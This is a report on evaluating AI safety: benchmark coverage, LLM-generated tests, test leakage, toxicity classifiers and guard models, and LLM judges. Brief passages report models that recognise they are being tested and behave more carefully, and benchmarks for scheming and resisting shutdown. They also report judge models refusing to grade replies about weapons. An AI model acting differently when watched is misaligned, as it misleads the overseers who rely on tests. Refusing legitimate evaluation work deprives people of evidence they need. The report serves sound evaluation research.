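AI developers also publish scores on fixed public benchmarks, and a regulator might accept those scores as evidence of safety. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to severe, large-scale harm. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each of the benchmarks' 194,955 questions with every listed capability or tendency the question tests.

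| Capability or tendency | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulation or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
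| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The percentages give each benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. They add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels.

Even the high numbers overstate coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the researchers count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a wrong answer to a chemistry question may only reflect missing knowledge, which is a different problem from inventing a refund policy. For bias, 96.4% of the questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view.

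Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that large developers commonly report, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the six test knowledge or reasoning, so it is unsurprising that they don't test whether a model evades oversight. The zeros show that scores on these popular benchmarks are poor evidence of compliance with the code, but other tests may cover the missing capabilities.

Gemini's labels are reasonably reliable for common categories. Experts labelled 597 of the questions, and Gemini's agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But questions about weapons or self-replication are so rare that a sample of this size may contain none, which makes the agreement figures weak evidence of whether Gemini would recognise one.

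Broader mappings from 2026 include more tests for these risks, but coverage is still uneven. Emmerson and colleagues found public benchmarks for all four of the code's main risks, including loss of control. Li and colleagues examined 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, which can act through software as well as produce text. Only six directly test tendencies within the agent, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Only five run the agent in a live or containerised environment, which is closer to real use than the simpler simulations in most of the others. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness.

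Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of these benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.10. The four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, so their rankings need not match. But a company could choose the benchmark that favours its model and truthfully report that the model is among the safest.

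How the results are combined can make as much difference as which tests are chosen. Emmerson and colleagues scored 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. When they counted only the worst reply across the versions of each item, instead of the average, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, dropped from 72 to 36.

The code of practice is about severe risks, so a suite could cover every item in it and still contain no question about the retailer's refund policy or how a chatbot treats a customer who writes poor English.

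### Shared blind spots

Using related language models to write the tests and grade the replies can hide a failure at both stages. Suppose the test writer, the chatbot being tested and the LLM judge all come from a model family that has never learned that a certain slang phrase refers to suicide. The test writer will not include the phrase. Even if a person adds it, the chatbot may reply cheerfully and the judge may label the reply acceptable, so the report will show no problem.

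SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, notes that Petri's judges often share an underlying model with the systems they grade and may inherit biases, such as a preference for certain styles of reply. Gupta and colleagues show that which model writes the tests also matters. When they asked several models for questions about politics, GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, different models ran the same scenarios on a model secretly instructed to become increasingly peppy. When Claude Opus 4.1 ran the scenarios, the instructed model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale. When GPT-5 ran them, the gap was about one point, so a tester who used only GPT-5 could have missed the quirk.

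Mixing models from different developers reduces the problem when one model family has a weakness the others lack. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used auditing agents from two companies and judges from three. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may all have missed the same slang.

Safety training can create another gap, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write or grade tests about them. Emmerson and colleagues chose Hermes to write their tests partly because it rarely refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of their two judges, declined to grade 12 of about 95 sampled replies, and ten of those 12 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Testers need to report such refusals separately, because they mean that evidence is missing about some of the most dangerous requests.

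### Tests that leak and tests that models recognise

A developer that trains a model on internet text may include published test questions and their answers. The model can then repeat a memorised answer, or refuse the exact request in the test, without behaving any better with customers. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI confirmed using data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4. The risk is widespread, since 89% of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use a fixed set of test data.

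For this reason, Emmerson and colleagues exclude replies to the published wording from their final scores. Yet each model's average score on the reworded items was within 3.5 points of its score on the originals. The models may have memorised little, or the new wording may have been close enough to the old for memorised answers to help. The invented workplaces had larger effects, lowering DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 72 to 52 and raising Claude Sonnet 5's from 86 to 91. Those changes are weak evidence of leakage, because the workplaces also put the models under new pressures.

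Anthropic gives the leakage of old tests into training data as one reason to generate new ones, though Gupta and colleagues warn that generated tests could end up there too. Bloom produces different conversations each time it runs, so two companies that use it do not run exactly the same test. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their settings with every score.

Besides leakage, a test can overstate a model's safety if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves more carefully than it would in real use. An implausible customer or conveniently placed incriminating emails may be enough for a model to recognise the test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios with more concrete detail and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditing agent for revision. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median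 of 47%. This measure relies mainly on models saying that they are in a test, so it can miss cases where a model recognises the test without saying so. The added realism also made the planted opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them.

A company testing its own product can avoid some artificial clues by using the instructions and software its customers will encounter. An add-on to the latest version of Petri does this.

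### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer's chatbot passes all 1,000 of its tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This 95% upper confidence bound is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

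If a retailer's chatbot passes all 1,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. Over 10 million conversations, that allows for up to 30,000 failures. To lower that limit to 30, the retailer would need a million tests without a failure.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set a maximum failure rate for an AI system and define the range of inputs it covers. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with the maximum. Levy and Perl take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Aviation authorities also control how engineers develop and document the software.

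The rule assumes that the tests are independent, which generated tests often are not. Bloom can produce 50 tests by inventing ten scenarios and making four variations of each. Fifty independent passes would put the bound at about 6%. But if every variation gives the same result as its original, the tester has only ten independent results, and the bound is about 26%. The shortcut 3/*n* gives 30% because it is less accurate for small *n*. Missed failures also raise the bound. If the detector has a recall of 50%, the bound for 1,000 clean tests doubles to 0.6%.

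Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. The retailer's 1,000 questions might all be in English, while 10% of its customers write in Spanish. If the chatbot misstates the refund policy in 10% of the Spanish conversations, the overall failure rate is at least 1%, or 100,000 failures in 10 million conversations. That is more than three times the 0.3% bound, which applies only to customers who ask the kinds of questions that were in the test. Levy and Perl likewise stress that the reliability of statistical verification depends on how testers choose the inputs.

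Making the tests more hostile doesn't solve this, because hostile questions may provoke far more failures than real customers would on the topics they cover and still miss other topics. A random sample of real conversations is a much better basis for the bound, but a company has no such sample before launch and may need customers' permission to use one afterwards.

### Generated tests and human testers

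To compare a program fairly with human red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail, researchers would give both the same system and budget, then count the different kinds of failure each found. Gupta and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between Bloom and an evaluation that Anthropic had already used to measure self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as the earlier evaluation, but the researchers had given it four example conversations that copied the earlier format. Without examples, Bloom produced a different format that was valid but provoked the bias less reliably.

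People also decide much of what the automated tools test for. Anthropic reports that most of the work on new Petri seeds goes into brainstorming possible behaviours, and it recommends drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues. Yu and colleagues suggest going further by letting outside red-teamers submit attacks and asking affected communities whether the scenarios match harms they have experienced. The retailer's complaints department would be a useful source. A program can turn one customer's complaint about a false promise of a 60-day refund into hundreds of new tests.

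## Classifiers that flag harmful language

Companies often use a toxicity classifier or a guard model to label the replies to tests about harmful language. They also run these programs in live products to screen customers' messages and the chatbot's replies. A mistake there affects someone directly, because the filter may take an ordinary refund request for abuse and cause the chatbot to refuse to answer, or it may miss an insult in a reply that the customer then reads.

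### From text to score to verdict

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. A publisher sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as threat, insult and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

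To build such a classifier, developers first have people label many thousands of comments as toxic or acceptable. They then train a neural network, which turns the words of each comment into numbers and uses adjustable weights to combine them into a single score. Training changes the weights until toxic comments tend to score higher than acceptable ones. The finished classifier uses these weights to score unlabelled comments.

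Scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API are easy to misread. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the comment is worse than one that scores 0.6. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service. In most real collections, a much smaller share of comments is toxic. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

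The operator of a classifier picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) shows how much this choice matters, using toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. The sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim scores 0.90, so a threshold of 0.70 flags only the sentence about the Muslim. A threshold of 0.65 would flag both sentences, along with more harmless text, while 0.95 would flag neither but would miss every real threat that scores below it. Changing the threshold trades false alarms against misses, but it doesn't remove the 0.22 gap between the two sentences.

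*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how several guard models reach a verdict. Google's ShieldGemma is asked whether a text violates a given policy. The program compares the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word and calculates a score, which needs a threshold to become a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. It doesn't report which kind of harm it found, so an operator who disagrees with a verdict has little information about the reason for it.

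### How a classifier learns the word and not its use

Jigsaw's own researchers documented the best-known flaw of toxicity classifiers early on. Their first models gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a network that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not. The data also included few examples from which the network could have learned a better rule.

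Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. This reduced the differences in false-positive rates between 51 identity terms by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The repair was partial, and it requires someone to list the words in advance.

Such a list is much harder to write when the classifier reacts to a whole dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, a score of 95%.

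A classifier trained on a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on the tweets in African American English, at 94% against 88%, because raters had labelled so many of them offensive and the classifier agreed. A company that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English and missed the higher rate of wrongly flagged tweets.

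The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to call it offensive. Ghimire later found a similar disparity in toxic-bert, which gave an average toxicity score of 0.28 to 10,000 tweets in African American English and 0.15 to 10,000 in standard American English. Nobody had checked how many of those tweets were harmless, so the comparison does not give a false-positive rate.

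Testers can check whether a classifier reacts to a word or to its use by putting the same word in sentences that use it differently. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this with 3,728 short English test cases, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. The cases include "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". They tested four models: two classifiers they had trained from BERT, an early language model, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases each model labelled correctly.

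| Type of case | Correct label | BERT, first data set | BERT, second data set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Slurs used to attack | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
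| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

Reclaimed slurs are insults that the targeted group has adopted as terms of pride or affection. All four models mislabelled most of them as hateful but almost never made that mistake with harmless swearing. This is likely because harmless swearing is common in training data, while friendly uses of slurs are rare.

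SiftNinja did well on negated hate because it flagged very little, catching only 9% of the hateful cases. The reclaimed-slur test is small, with 81 cases built on five slurs. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

### Do newer guard models solve the problem?

These older results may not hold for newer guard models. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and PolyGuard covers 17; both were released in 2025. Many guard models also apply a written policy that the operator can read and sometimes change. Two studies from 2026 test how much this helps.

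In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive keywords, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. Sabadin and Harding run Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston is a senior adviser there, so all three have an interest in showing that existing systems react to words rather than to behaviour. They disclose this. They tested no commercial products, including their own, and released their code and results so that others can check them.

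The test cases came from HateCheck and from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends it to ten more languages with cases that native speakers wrote or checked. For each language, Sabadin and colleagues used about 140 statements of implicit hate, which contain no slur, swear word or explicit insult (for example, that a group of people "belong in a zoo"). They compared these with harmless statements that resemble hate, such as negated hate and replies that quote hate to condemn it. Reclaimed slurs appear only in the English cases, because most of the other languages have no direct equivalents.

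A badly chosen threshold can make a system look worse than it is, so the researchers used AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

For comparison, the researchers scored individual native speakers on the same cases by averaging each speaker's recall and specificity. A speaker who recognises 90% of the hate and accepts 80% of the harmless statements scores 0.85. This average equals the AUC for yes-or-no labels, so it can be compared with the software's AUC. The comparison slightly favours the software, because its score is based on its whole ranking while a person's is based only on yes-or-no labels.

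Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and three systems in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless statements as hateful.

The newer models were still much better than the older methods. In English, the keyword list scored 0.43 and the toxicity classifier 0.52, so neither could separate implicit hate from harmless text that resembles it. The larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87, compared with 0.99 for native speakers. Over nine of the languages, the small Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65 and the two larger models each averaged 0.81.

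The larger models did only slightly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. The small Qwen3Guard scored 0.55 in Arabic, and both larger models scored 0.59. In Hindi, all three scored 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so people could tell the statements apart. PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both languages, so listing a language as supported doesn't guarantee that a classifier works well in it.

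These results come from short, invented statements, with only about 20 sentence templates per language for implicit hate. The three guard models were also tested outside their intended use, which is judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. That mismatch may explain some of the false alarms, but it explains the gap between languages less convincingly because it applied to every language.

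### Why one group can suffer both errors

Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging text produces more false alarms and fewer misses for any one group of users. But a classifier that relies on particular words can produce many of both for the same group. It may flag a gay man's post about queer rights because it associates "queer" with abuse, then miss "people like that belong in a zoo" when someone says it to him, because the sentence contains no suspicious word. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags LGBTQ content and African American English too often, yet misses much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups.

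The larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard show how the two errors vary by language. The figures are percentages from the study by Sabadin and colleagues.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
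| Polish | 31.1 | 18.6 | 63.9 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed almost three times as much hate there as in any language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present this as a case of one language getting the worst of both errors. The evidence is weaker for the false alarms than for the misses, because PolyGuard's false-alarm rates differed by 12.3 points between the best and worst languages, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. The data do support a narrower claim, that Arabic speakers got at least as many false alarms as speakers of most other languages and much less protection.

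Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hate in Hindi, but it also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language. A company that reports only false positives can hide such a failure, even by accident, because Hindi speakers would appear to get the best treatment.

The keyword list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, but the test cases are in the Latin letters that many people use online. The list matched nothing, so it had a false-positive rate of zero but missed every hateful statement. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi statements but flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

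A buyer therefore needs to know how often the classifier misses harmful text and how often it flags harmless text in each language its customers use, with enough test cases to trust both rates. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester uses 100 cases per language, the measured rates for the best and worst languages will still differ by about nine points by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is ten points higher than the rest. Measuring both error rates therefore requires about 200 harmful cases and 200 harmless ones per language.

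### What a written policy can fix

A written policy should help most where a word has several uses, because the policy can specify which uses are acceptable. Chance and Chang tested this with 300 English social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses according to most of their labellers. They tested four moderation systems (ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation) and four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, with Perspective as a baseline.

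The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority label. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system except Llama 3 had a negative kappa, and Llama 3 reached only 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, after the researchers had added definitions to their prompts.

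The low agreement is partly due to differences in what the people and the software were given. The community members were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question. The basic prompt for the language models didn't mention this, and systems such as WildGuard received only the text. The same words could well be an attack if they came from an outsider, so the two sets of ratings partly measured different things. The sample is also small, and most of the systems date from 2024, so current models may do better.

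Chance and Chang then gave the systems more explicit instructions. Most received a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the post's author belonged to the group. The F1 score for finding reclaimed posts, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The researchers could not steer Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard this way because their outputs are fixed.

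ShieldGemma's improvement, from 0.45 to 0.64, was among the largest, but it is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation then fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell further for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. The new sentence worked much like a higher threshold. The model stopped flagging many reclaimed posts, which were the majority, but became more likely to miss real abuse.

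A model can fail to apply even a clear policy. Llama Guard 3's policy on hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a slur among members of the group it targets does neither, but the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

Some of the missing information is not in the text. A policy can allow a group's members to use a slur among themselves, but a program cannot determine from one anonymous post whether its author is a member. An operator could tell the program to assume membership, as the longer prompt did, but that assumption would also protect outsiders who use the word as an attack. Chance and Chang suggest that platforms send such cases to human reviewers.

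### The end of Perspective API

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will remain active only until 31 December. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool and changes in its own mission.

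The closure affects work on language models as well as comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training text. Using it for both is risky. If a developer removes all the text that Perspective flags, the model may learn less African American English, and its Perspective score will not show the loss.

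Old scores were already hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark also changed. A company could therefore have failed a check one year and passed it the next with the same chatbot.

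After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rerun those tests. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not get its scores for any others.

Perspective has no complete replacement. Detoxify, the successor to toxic-bert, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the model's name, so scores could shift again. A company can download Llama Guard or ShieldGemma and keep the same version, but it also has to record its policy prompt, because rewording the prompt can change the verdicts.

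A retailer that used Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 cannot reuse that threshold with another classifier, because the two scales differ. It will need people to label a sample of its chatbot's replies in each language its customers use, so that it can choose a new threshold based on the new classifier's errors.

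## Language models as judges of harm

A retailer that is replacing Perspective could also use a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, instead of a specialised classifier. The retailer could write its rules in plain English and ask the model whether each of its chatbot's replies breaks them. It could then check for false refund promises as well as threats and insults, and change a rule by editing a sentence. How far it can trust the verdicts depends on the rule and the kind of reply.

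### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge usually receives a rubric, the customer's message and the chatbot's reply. The rubric describes what counts as a violation and how to format the verdict. Some testers add a reference answer or a few examples graded by people. The judge returns a label or a score, sometimes with a short explanation. It can also compare two replies and pick the safer one.

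Rubrics can be very short. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, the judges had to reply with only YES or NO when asked whether an answer "adheres to ethical and safety standards". The prompt classed refusals and nonsense as safe but didn't define the standards.

To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the replies it assessed and measure how often it agrees with them. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this agreement is weak evidence if the people had vague instructions or the judge had different ones. They looked at three papers that used the same human ratings of news summaries to validate judges of "fluency". One gave its judge the original definition, one gave it a new definition and one gave it none.

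### Why raw agreement can mislead

Suppose two judges each grade two sets of 1,000 replies. Harm is rare in the first set and common in the second.

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges label the reply acceptable | 980 | 490 |
| Only judge A labels it harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Only judge B labels it harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Both judges label it harmful | 0 | 490 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
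| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.01 | 0.96 |

In the first set, each judge flags ten replies, and they never flag the same one. They still agree on 98% of replies because both label almost everything acceptable, but chance alone would produce that much agreement, so alpha is about zero. In the second set, they also disagree on 20 replies, but both flag another 490 as harmful.

An alpha near zero doesn't prove that the judges are bad, because a few replies determine its value when harm is this rare. But the 98% isn't evidence that the judges can recognise harm.

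### Violence and regulated advice

This happens with real judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 300 requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini answered all the requests, and the researchers translated the requests and replies from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every reply.

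The table shows how much the six judges agreed with one another on the English replies. The first figure is Krippendorff's alpha and the second is raw agreement.

| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it a refusal? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
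| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed no better than chance on whether financial advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe because a language model should not give such advice, while other judges accepted most of it. This disagreement is about policy, so a rubric that states whether the chatbot may give financial advice might settle it.

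Individual judges were also inconsistent across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's alpha for safety across the six languages was 0.80 for violence but 0.46 for advice. It labelled one English reply safe despite the lack of a warning, but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked one. Command A's safety verdicts on advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.09.

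The two groups differ partly because GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests, and a refusal is easy to recognise in any language. The judges might have agreed much less about replies that subtly encouraged violence. The study also has no human labels, so it shows whether the judges were consistent but not whether they were right.

### Wording and style

A judge's verdict can also change when only the style of a reply changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time.

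The four judges were models trained specifically to recognise harm. When the replies read like stories, the judge from the HarmBench safety benchmark missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones, up from six. ShieldGemma missed 35, up from 25, and WildGuard missed six, up from one. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but its false alarms rose from six to nine. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate. With only 50 harmful replies, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the HarmBench judge's result is unlikely to be. A chatbot that writes in a narrative style could look safer than one that gives the same dangerous advice in a list.

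*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general-purpose models, all now at least two years old, on choosing the safer of two replies. In one test the replies were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a reply that contains an apology is usually safe.

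The effect was much smaller under realistic conditions. When the researchers compared replies from two different models, adding an apology to every reply from one of them changed that model's share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the replies had a larger effect, changing the share of wins by up to 29 points, so testers should run every comparison in both orders. Making a reply longer without changing its meaning had almost no effect, although testers often worry that judges favour long answers.

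Some judges also gave different verdicts on identical input. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on 5.7% of pairs in a second run, at a setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Most of these changes cancelled out, and overall win shares moved by less than one point. The variation matters more to someone who acts on a single verdict, for example by blocking a reply.

The 11 judges agreed with the majority of three human raters 62% to 71% of the time, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at ignoring apologies. If most of the safe replies in a validation sample contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will score well, then fail when a chatbot apologises but still gives the dangerous answer. Command R Plus was the least affected by apologies. Both researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the model, though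 another Cohere model, Command R, was strongly biased against apologies.

### Replies from red-team tests

The worst results come from red-team tests, which deliberately provoke harmful output. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers collected replies from four open models under such pressure and ran an automated judge over them. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that the judge had flagged. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful, so nearly four out of five flags were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round and gives the harmful share as 78%.)

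The researchers then tested four other judges, all specialised safety models from 2024, on a subset in which half the replies were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than random guessing. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For example, JailJudge's AUC on replies from Llama 3.1 8B was between 0.48 and 0.64, and random guessing would score 0.5.

These figures come from hard cases, because one judge had already flagged every reply in the sample as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of the output in such tests and that judges usually label correctly, as well as any harmful replies the first judge missed. This makes the study much better evidence about false alarms than about missed harm. The human labelers also counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work, so a judge that followed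 a different rule would disagree with some labels without having misread the reply.

False alarms especially distort red-teaming results because testers often count an attempt as successful if the judge flags any one of many replies. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 harmless replies is 63%. A method will therefore appear to succeed more often just by producing more replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

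### Where judges match people

Several studies from 2026 report much better results, some of them with current models. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the chatbot had shown a particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulating the user, and its agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.95. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.86 when judging whether 185 replies in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two gave usable harmful information.

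*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests how models handle cultural norms, had GPT-5.5 sort 200 replies into appropriate, evasive and harmful. GPT-5.5's kappa with the human labels was 0.72, close to the 0.78 between the two human raters. It did best on harmful replies, at 0.80, and worst on evasive ones, at 0.62.

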